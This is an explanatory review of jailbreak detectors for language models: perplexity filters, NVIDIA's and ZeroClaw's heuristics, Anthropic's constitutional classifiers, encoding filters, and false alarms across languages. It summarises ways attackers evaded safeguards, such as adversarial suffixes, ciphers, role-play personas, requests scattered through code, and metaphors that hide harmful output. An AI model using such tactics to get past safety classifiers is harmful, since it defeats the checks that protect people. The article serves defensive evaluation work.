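Matching the sources, as in SALLIE's injection test, removes much of the problem but doesn't guarantee that the result carries over to new attacks. In the image part of the same study, SALLIE on Gemma 3 had an overall catch rate of 71%, but it caught 99% of the injections from one benchmark and none of the 140 from another.

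Thresholds are equally sensitive to the choice of data. Azov and colleagues set every threshold in their comparison aiming to flag at most 0.1% of harmless text, using validation prompts that were mainly exam questions. On the harmless test prompts, SALLIE flagged 6% on Gemma 3, and the perplexity filter flagged 33%. Hu and colleagues set SALO's threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. They expect a negligible rate on everyday prompts, which are easier, but did not measure it.

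A fair test of whether jailbreaks are outliers would fit the detector only to harmless prompts, including Zulu, Base64, fiction and long documents. It would set the threshold before anyone looked at an attack, then compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts of the same length, language and format. If the jailbreaks still stood out, something other than those three properties would be making them unusual.

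## What deployed systems use

Some software for running language models includes a perplexity filter, but operators usually have to switch it on. Anthropic, which has published results from real traffic, instead uses classifiers trained to recognise harmful content. Operators choose methods that are efficient and accurate enough to use, so their choices provide little evidence about why jailbreaks work.

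### NVIDIA's jailbreak heuristics

NeMo Guardrails is a library from the chip maker NVIDIA that developers use to put checks around a language model. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the library's documentation, describes two perplexity tests, which both use a larger version of GPT-2. One computes the perplexity of the start and the end of a prompt separately, and flags the prompt if either is too high:

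$$\max(\text{PPL}_{\text{prefix}},\ \text{PPL}_{\text{suffix}}) > 1845.65$$

NVIDIA reports that this test catches 49 of 50 machine-made prefix and suffix attacks and flags 0.04% of legitimate prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the catch rate is weak evidence of how well the test would catch others. The false-positive rate is more informative, though NVIDIA warns that it will be significantly higher for code and for languages other than English. The test also examines only prompts of more than 20 words. It uses spaces to count words, so it would skip most prompts in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

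The other test divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity:

$$\frac{\text{length}}{\text{PPL}} > 89.79$$

This test divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, so it flags prompts that are long and predictable. A prompt with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 25 scores 120 and is flagged. If stranger wording raised the perplexity to 50, the score would fall to 60 and the prompt would pass. According to the documentation, jailbreaks typically raise perplexity, but higher perplexity makes this test less likely to flag a prompt.

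NVIDIA computed the score for jailbreaks and legitimate prompts from AdvBench and two other collections, and added 1,000 ordinary instructions to the legitimate set:

| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Legitimate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The default threshold is the mean score of the jailbreaks. It catches 31.19% of them and flags 7.44% of the legitimate prompts. Lowering it to 18.78 would catch between half and three-quarters of the jailbreaks, but it would also flag a quarter of the legitimate prompts. Raising it can't separate the two groups either, because a legitimate prompt has the highest score.

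The medians may differ only because jailbreaks are longer than other prompts, so the difference doesn't prove that jailbreaks are more predictable. Length can also lower perplexity, because a model has more context for predicting the later tokens of a long text. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand, it found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled a developer's standing instructions, which also tend to be long and orderly.

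NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends the tests as an alternative that needs less computation than having a language model check every prompt. They take about 0.1 seconds per prompt on a graphics processor and about 2 seconds on an ordinary processor. Developers have to add them to a configuration file, and the documentation has no figures on how many do. If the server that runs the tests goes down, the library lets every prompt through without reporting an error to the application.

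NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* describes a trained classifier that works on embeddings of the prompt. The company considers the classifier ready for commercial use. Developers who use NeMo Guardrails can choose this classifier, the perplexity tests or both.

### A suffix filter for agents

ZeroClaw is a framework for building AI agents, first released in February 2026. ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026) describes a much simpler filter that needs no language model. It sorts the last few dozen characters of a message into classes, such as letters, digits and punctuation, and measures how predictable each character's class is from the one before. This method resembles the n-gram filter that Boreiko and colleagues built from pairs of tokens, but ignores which words the message contains. A suffix of random English words would probably pass, since its letters and spaces follow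 the usual pattern.

The filter also checks the share of punctuation and looks for tokens that mix letters, digits and symbols. Both features are common in adversarial suffixes, but also in file paths, web addresses and code. ZeroClaw leaves the filter off by default and advises operators to keep it off unless they need it. Operators who turn it on can raise the perplexity threshold if they see false positives, raise the punctuation threshold to block fewer technical strings, and exempt short messages, for which the statistics are weak. The guide sets a speed target of under 50 milliseconds but gives no detection or false-positive rates. *Module perplexity* documents the same kind of filter in another software library.

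### Classifiers that judge content

Anthropic's approach (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons lets the model explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write example requests and answers for each category, then used these examples to train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for the model's output. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

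The training examples also included translations, paraphrases and versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. A classifier trained this way learns to recognise the same request in many forms, whereas a perplexity filter gives those forms different scores and has no information about their shared meaning. Checking the output also helps, because a harmful answer may be recognisable whether the prompt was strange or ordinary.

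The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the jailbreaks they reported got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to deploy.

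The most successful attackers mainly reworded harmful questions to sound harmless or got very long answers that happened to include points on the grader's list. Neither tactic requires improbable text, although the published example of a reworded question has odd punctuation.

A revised version of Anthropic's classifiers was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that this increase wasn't statistically significant.

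That version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons together, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Even a system that classifies requests by meaning refuses more legitimate ones as it covers more subjects.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers found ways around the separate classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through a piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or metaphors, or call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier to counter these attacks, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The metaphors had worked because the output classifier lacked the context to decode them, and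 that can happen even when the wording is not improbable.

Reading both sides of every conversation with a large classifier is expensive, so the final system begins with a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe costs almost nothing, because the model computes the activations anyway. If its score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two:

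$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers trained the probe on labelled harmful and harmless conversations, so it isn't an outlier detector. In training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger it. It was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions, but it made different mistakes, so combining it with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

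The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations the probe sent on would therefore have ended in a refusal. Jain and colleagues had suggested using perplexity in a similar way, with a high score leading to further checks. But a perplexity filter would pass on few fluent jailbreaks, so the later checks would miss most of them.

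Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by red-teamers | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (last generation) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
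| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers are people who attack a system to test it. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison is generous, because the table gives the last generation a rate of only 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Two of the other designs flagged less traffic than the final one. The post describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all traffic, so some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful.

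The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. If the final system were only as robust as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between trials.

No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system during the trial. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-classifier cascade in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic also acknowledges in its post that a bounty programme for the original classifiers uncovered one universal jailbreak.

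### Jailbreaks found in the wild

Most jailbreaks that people share online are long and readable. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built JailbreakHub, a collection of 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as the other prompts. Most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in a game or story. The researchers didn't measure perplexity, but a perplexity filter has little to detect in this kind of text. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) likewise describes the jailbreaks in its datasets as mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore the rules.

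The comparison probably understates how much longer jailbreaks are than everyday messages, because the other prompts came from the same forums and websites, where people share elaborate instructions they expect to reuse. For this reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with real chatbot conversations.

The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023, but it can't show how common readable jailbreaks are, because the researchers deliberately left out machine-made ones, which they considered less prevalent and more expensive to use. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from only 76 templates on the website JailbreakChat, weighted by user votes to approximate each template's popularity. The templates are reused with different harmful requests, so the wording varies far less than the dataset's size suggests.

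Piet and colleagues trained a language model to detect these jailbreaks. With weekly retraining on its own labels, it caught 99.7% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But it caught only 12% of prompts with machine-made suffixes, which were absent from its training data. A perplexity filter could help here, but the researchers instead used a test that doesn't depend on whether the text looks strange. They separated the suspected jailbreak from its harmful request, attached it to other harmful requests and checked whether a model complied. This caught 59% of the suffix prompts.

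*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) presents JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. It includes the output of automated attacks, which can produce thousands of prompts with little effort, so the collection reflects what researchers have released more than what attackers send.

Experts who attack well-defended systems seem to use stranger text than people on forums do. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 19 used ciphers, and most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers working against deployed safeguards. The researchers chose them for variety, so the proportion isn't an estimate of how common ciphers are. Still, a cipher makes sense against a classifier that judges content, because it hides the content. An attacker facing only a perplexity filter would have more reason to write fluent prose. How strange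 the collected jailbreaks are may therefore depend partly on the defences the attackers faced.

### Safeguards that companies don't disclose

Companies have a security reason to keep their filters secret, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of theirs for that reason. Outsiders can't rule out that a commercial service also measures perplexity, or assess how well such a filter works. Public information about OpenAI's system suggests that it focuses on subject matter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it first uses a fast classifier to identify conversations about high-risk topics such as biology, then runs a more compute-intensive check on those conversations.

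Testing a service from outside can show that its behaviour changed without showing what caused the change. Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreaks they tried succeeded less than 10% of the time on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, and inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. A perplexity filter probably wouldn't produce that result unless the new words happened to be more predictable. A safeguard that recognised known jailbreaks fits better, but training the model to refuse them could have had much the same effect.

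## Who is wrongly flagged

Few prompts are attacks, so a filter can catch most attacks and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 7% of the legitimate prompts raises about 70,700 alarms, of which only 800, or 1.1%, are attacks. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the legitimate prompts, about 44% of its alarms would be attacks.

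The attack rate in this example is an assumption. The other two figures are close to results from early tests by Jain and colleagues, whose filters wrongly flagged 6% to 9% of everyday instructions on average. Their windowed filter caught about 80% of suffixes from a search that also optimized for low perplexity. It would catch far fewer fluent jailbreaks, so the example is favorable to the filter.

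If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $c$ the share of attacks that the filter catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

With a catch rate of 80%, this gives:

| Attacks among all prompts | Share of alarms that are attacks, at 7% false positives | Share at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 89% |
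| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 7% |

Catching more attacks barely reduces the share of alarms that are false. At a 7% false-positive rate, 98.6% of a filter's alarms would be false even if it caught all 1,000 attacks. Piet and colleagues therefore made a very low false-positive rate their main goal, and judged their detector by how many attacks it caught at rates such as 0.1%.

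If the service blocked everything the filter flagged, it would refuse about 87 legitimate prompts for each attack it stopped, and some of those attacks would have failed anyway. If staff reviewed the flagged prompts instead, they might stop taking the alarms seriously. Alon and Kamfonas mention this problem, called alarm fatigue, and cite a review of it in medical monitoring.

A false-positive rate is an average, so it can hide a group of users who are nearly always flagged. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts are in a language that the filter always flags, and it flags 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is only 1.1%, but people who write in that language can't use the service.

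### Harmless text that scores high

In Alon and Kamfonas's trial, the legitimate prompts with high perplexity were mostly single words or short phrases from conversations, particularly ones with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or irregular symbols.

Some one-word messages, including "yes", "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity score, presumably because GPT-2 had no earlier text from which to predict a single token. Such messages make sense only as replies, so a filter could score them more sensibly by giving the model the earlier conversation.

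One typing error can be enough to cross a threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The last sentence scores above 997, the best single threshold in the trial by Alon and Kamfonas. The same error would raise the score less in a longer message, so people who write short messages and don't correct their spelling are most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

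In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), a perplexity filter with a threshold of 400 flagged safe prompts for image generators about as often as it flagged attacks.

Using a trained classifier instead of perplexity doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate on unfamiliar text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless data that AI agents receive from their tools. The classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in one set of agent tasks and 66.9% in another, where the outputs were in JSON. Because an agent often needs several outputs to finish a task, the flags in the first set would have stopped 69.1% of its tasks.

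Another detector, from Horizon-Labs, flagged less than 1% of the outputs in both sets, so the high rates were avoidable. Detectors ranked similarly on the two sets, but a detector's false-positive rate on ordinary text didn't predict its ranking on either. Developers therefore need to test a filter on the kinds of text it will receive.

### How language changes the measurement

Perplexity is an average per token, and the number of tokens in a text depends heavily on its language. Most tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, build their vocabulary from strings that occur often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while the tokeniser breaks words in other scripts into letters or even parts of letters.

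Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared how tokenisers split 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from an online shop's software, but splits the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why" into six tokens.

The table shows how many tokens the translations use per token in the English version. XLM-R is a multilingual model, and Shan is a language of Myanmar.

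| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Bulgarian | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Shan | 18.8 | 15.1 | 4.4 |

A translation into Arabic can therefore be much less probable than the English original and still have lower perplexity. Suppose an English sentence has 20 tokens and a total surprisal of 80. Its average surprisal is 4, so its perplexity is about 55. The Arabic version has 88 tokens under GPT-2. If its total surprisal is 200, its perplexity is only about 10. If the total is 500, its perplexity is about 290. In general, for a translation $B$ of a text $A$,

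$$\text{PPL}_B > \text{PPL}_A \quad \text{only if} \quad \frac{\text{total surprisal of } B}{\text{total surprisal of } A} > \frac{\text{tokens in } B}{\text{tokens in } A}$$

A model that has seen little Arabic predicts the next word of Arabic text poorly, which raises perplexity. But when a word is split into many small pieces, the later pieces are often easy to guess from the earlier ones, which lowers perplexity. A single perplexity threshold could therefore wrongly flag ordinary text in one language and miss gibberish in another.

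GPT-2 is a particularly poor choice for multilingual filters, although Alon and Kamfonas used a version of it, as did NVIDIA. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, reports that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probability estimates for languages other than English. Replacing GPT-2 with the newer GPT-Neo improved the detector's results on multilingual text. But a new scoring model also needs a new threshold because, as Boreiko and colleagues point out, perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

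Scoring a prompt in windows also puts languages that need more tokens at a disadvantage. A window of 10 tokens covers a phrase in English but perhaps only two or three words in Arabic. A text with more tokens also contains more windows, which raises the risk of a false alarm. In the earlier example, the risk was 18% for a report with 200 windows. If that report was in English, an Arabic translation would have about 880 windows with GPT-2's tokeniser, and the risk would be 59% even if each window were no more likely to exceed the threshold than an English one.

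Dividing the surprisal by characters instead of tokens doesn't solve this. The Chinese translations in the study by Petrov and colleagues have only about a third as many characters as the English originals, so if the total surprisal were equal, the Chinese version would have about three times as much per character. Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, would work better for Chinese, but Shan needs nearly four times as many bytes as English for the same text.

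Better training data can reduce these differences but may not remove them. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages. The number of tokens needed for the same content still varied widely between languages after the study controlled for vocabulary size and the amount and content of the training data.

### A filter that counts characters per token

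The tendency of tokenisers to break up unfamiliar text can itself be a warning sign. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use it to detect ciphers and encodings with almost no extra computation, since a language model has to tokenise every prompt anyway. Their filter computes

$$\text{characters per token} = \frac{\text{characters in the prompt}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

and flags a prompt if the result is too low. In one example, a passage of 613 characters becomes 128 tokens under the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter flags the cipher and passes the original.

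Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The filter was at least 99.1% accurate for every encoding with each of four tokenisers. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals, which fits the finding in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that heavy encodings can have low perplexity.

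The accuracy figures allow only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the filter was 99.6% accurate for four of the five encodings. The most likely reason for the identical figures is that it caught nearly all the encoded prompts and wrongly flagged the same English originals each time. Since the originals made up half of each comparison, this would mean that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 8,000 of every million legitimate prompts.

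All the encoded prompts in this test were made from ordinary prompts, most of them harmless, so the results show that the filter can detect encoding but not that it can detect attacks. It would probably also flag a programmer who pastes a Base64 string and asks why it won't decode.

The filter's performance dropped sharply when Zychlinski and Kainan added Chinese and Arabic. Measurements by Petrov and colleagues help explain why. A Chinese translation has about a third as many characters as the English text, but GPT-4's tokeniser splits it into almost twice as many tokens. If English averages 4.8 characters per token, Chinese averages about 0.9 and Arabic about 1.4, both well below the filter's thresholds of 2.69 to 2.92. GPT-4o has a newer tokeniser, so its figures will differ. But even if a tokeniser used the same number of tokens for both languages, Chinese would average only about 1.6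 characters per token, because the translation has fewer characters.

Zychlinski and Kainan's solution was to add GPT-2's tokeniser. It often splits a Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens that mean nothing alone, and decoding each of these separately produces at least one placeholder character. The decoded pieces together are then longer than the original text:

$$\frac{\sum_t \text{length of decoded token } t}{\text{length of the prompt}} \; \begin{cases} > 1 & \text{for scripts such as Chinese and Arabic} \\ = 1 & \text{for Latin letters and digits} \end{cases}$$

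For example, GPT-2 needs six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?"), so the ratio is at least 2. The filter can then apply its usual threshold only to prompts with a ratio of 1.

Exempting Chinese and Arabic scripts from the test protects people who write in them, but it also means the filter can't detect an encoded Arabic prompt. Zychlinski and Kainan left such prompts out because they found little evidence that such attacks work.

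The extra tokeniser also wouldn't help people who write a less common language in Latin letters. For example, Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, averages about 2.4 characters per token by the same calculation with GPT-4's tokeniser, which is below all four thresholds. Newer tokenisers may handle Tumbuka better, but someone should test the filter on languages like this before using it to block prompts.

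### Non-native English writers

The best-known evidence that perplexity can disadvantage a group of writers comes from detectors of AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

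But this harm doesn't transfer directly to jailbreak filters, because AI-text detectors flag text with low perplexity. Language models tend to write predictable text, and Liang and colleagues suggest that non-native writers also score low because they use a narrower range of words and grammar. A perplexity filter for jailbreaks flags high scores, so it should be less likely to flag their writing.

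A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors labelled the essays as human-written about 88% of the time, according to Optics & Photonics News. The same edits would probably move the essays closer to a jailbreak filter's threshold, though nobody seems to have tested this.

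Non-native writers could still be wrongly flagged in other ways. Spelling mistakes and words from another language can raise perplexity sharply, especially in short messages. Some jailbreak filters also flag predictable text. For example, NVIDIA's test divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, so a long prompt in plain, repetitive English could exceed the threshold.

The 61% figure is also out of date for AI-text detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for two current detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers lowered its confidence threshold and also counted essays it labelled a mix of human and AI writing. These rates cover all applicants, so they don't show whether the gap between native and non-native writers has closed.

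The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays. Similarly, the more prompts someone sends to a chatbot, the more likely they are to be wrongly flagged at least once. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate prompts and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate prompts has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

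### Role-play, fiction and alarming words

Writers, game designers and teachers often ask a model to play a character, which is also a common jailbreak technique. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often four detectors flag harmless prompts of this kind. The detectors are for models that take both images and text, so the results may not carry over to text alone.

Jing and colleagues started with 218 harmless image-question pairs. They rewrote the questions to give the model a role, a response style or a constraint on its behaviour. In another version, they added dangerous-sounding words but kept the request harmless. In a separate test, they used harmless prompts that were unusual in other ways, such as long questions, questions with several reasoning steps and instructions in a template.

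| Detector | Harmless role-play flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Other unusual harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 6.9% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| HiddenDetect, 13-billion-parameter version | 8.7% | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| HiddenDetect, 7-billion-parameter version | 11.5% | 44.5% | 29.8% |
| JailDAM | 34.0% | 81.7% | 34.9% |

SelfGuard did best, but Jing and colleagues built both the detector and these tests. They also trained it on harmless examples from a newer version of the collection the test questions came from, which probably helped it classify those questions as normal.

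It isn't clear how much of the 6.9% is due to role-play, because the study doesn't give a rate for the same questions without it. In a separate experiment with different thresholds, the precision and recall at the best-performing threshold imply about 12 false alarms among 218 harmless inputs, or 5.5%. The 6.9% rate with role-play corresponds to 15 among 218. If the thresholds and inputs were comparable, role-play made little difference to SelfGuard's false-alarm rate.

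Every detector flagged alarming words more often than role-play. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes the same weakness in text filters, whose false positives often involved terms such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in harmless historical or medical discussions. A filter may therefore be more likely to flag a crime novelist's story for its subject than for being fiction.

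No published test appears to measure how often jailbreak detectors flag harmless poems or short stories. The closest text-only evidence is the FrameShield test by Farzam and colleagues, which included harmless requests in fictional settings. In one request, the user asks for advice on preventing piracy while the model plays a consultant on a film script. But the test gives only the rough false-positive estimates mentioned earlier, which differ greatly between models.

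A perplexity filter would probably pass most conventional fiction, because it had lower perplexity than everyday conversation in the study of metaphor novelty. The filter is more likely to wrongly flag nonsense verse, invented languages and heavy dialect, which contain words or spellings that are rare in a model's training data. An easy test would be to run a filter on different kinds of published poems and stories and report the false-positive rate for each.

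### Thresholds for each language

A detector can treat languages more equally by giving each its own threshold. For example, a developer could set the Arabic threshold at the score that 99.9% of harmless Arabic prompts fall below, and do the same for Finnish. This avoids comparing perplexities across languages, although harmless poetry or code could still score high.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a detector that uses embeddings instead of perplexity. The detector flags a prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of any of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. The embeddings come from a multilingual model, so a Russian prompt can match an English one with the same meaning.

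They tested it on English prompts and machine translations of them. These are the results for one benchmark, with Google Translate:

| Language | Harmless prompts flagged at a single setting | Attacks caught at that setting | Attacks caught with false positives limited to 1% in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 98% | 26% |
| Russian | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Chinese | 52% | 89% | 23% |
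| Arabic | 46% | 83% | 21% |

With a single threshold for all languages, English speakers had the most false alarms, presumably because harmless English prompts share wording and style with the English attacks on the list. Limiting false positives separately in each language made the catch rates much more equal, but also much lower. With these limits, the detector caught 82% to 92% of attacks in these four languages on a benchmark of standard jailbreak templates, but only 3% to 6% on the most varied benchmark. Separate thresholds can therefore spread errors more fairly across languages, but the detector still isn't useful where its signal is weak.

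At the single setting, the detector flagged 46% of harmless Arabic prompts translated by Google Translate but 29% of those translated by another system. Because the rate depended on the translator, these results may not apply to Arabic that people write themselves.

Setting a threshold requires a lot of harmless text in each language. If a filter flagged none of 3,000 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Collecting that many realistic prompts is easy for Arabic but may be hard for Shan. The filter also has to identify the language, which is difficult when a message is very short or mixes languages. If some languages have looser thresholds, attackers can write in those.

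### Multilingual detectors

Another approach is to train a detector on many languages from the start. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in 11 languages. The researchers translated English prompts with a language model, translated the results back, and kept only the translations that preserved the original meaning. Training moved jailbreaks with similar aims closer together in the detector's internal space, whatever their language, and moved harmless prompts away from them.

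The detector's F1 score was 98.5% overall and averaged 97.1% on languages absent from its training data. That is promising, because an outlier detector would probably flag a language just because it was unfamiliar. But F1 combines missed attacks with false alarms, so if the test had the same mix of prompts as the full dataset, a score of 97.1% could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to about 3.3%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a 3.3% rate would produce about 33 false alarms for every attack.

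The F1 score also doesn't measure how false alarms are distributed across languages. Before deployment, a developer would need to measure the false-positive rate for each language on prompts written by people who speak it.

### Checking a flagged prompt again

False alarms do less damage if a flag triggers another check instead of a block. Suppose a better classifier checks the 70,700 prompts flagged in the opening example, and flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the legitimate prompts. That leaves 760 attacks and about 700 legitimate prompts. Attacks rise from 1.1% to 52% of flagged prompts, and the service needs to run the more compute-intensive classifier on only 7% of its traffic. Anthropic's deployed system works similarly, though its first stage is a trained probe rather than a perplexity filter.

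The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes:

$$\text{final false-positive rate} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{legitimate}) \times P(\text{confirmed} \mid \text{flagged, legitimate})$$

If the filter flags a harmless prompt because it is in Shan, and the classifier also has trouble with Shan, the extra check won't help much. An average over all languages could hide this problem too.

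Another option is to answer the flagged prompt more safely. Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites the prompt before the main model sees it. The rewrite should preserve the meaning of an ordinary request but change an adversarial suffix enough to stop it working. They found that paraphrasing could make answers worse, so they suggested using it mainly on prompts a detector had already flagged. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also raises the possibility of applying other defences to high-perplexity prompts instead of refusing them.

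For most users, a slightly worse answer is better than a refusal. But paraphrasing would be a bad choice for someone who wants help with the metre of a poem or a bug in a program, because that help depends on the exact text. A classifier that runs on the original text would serve those users better, even if they had to wait a little longer.
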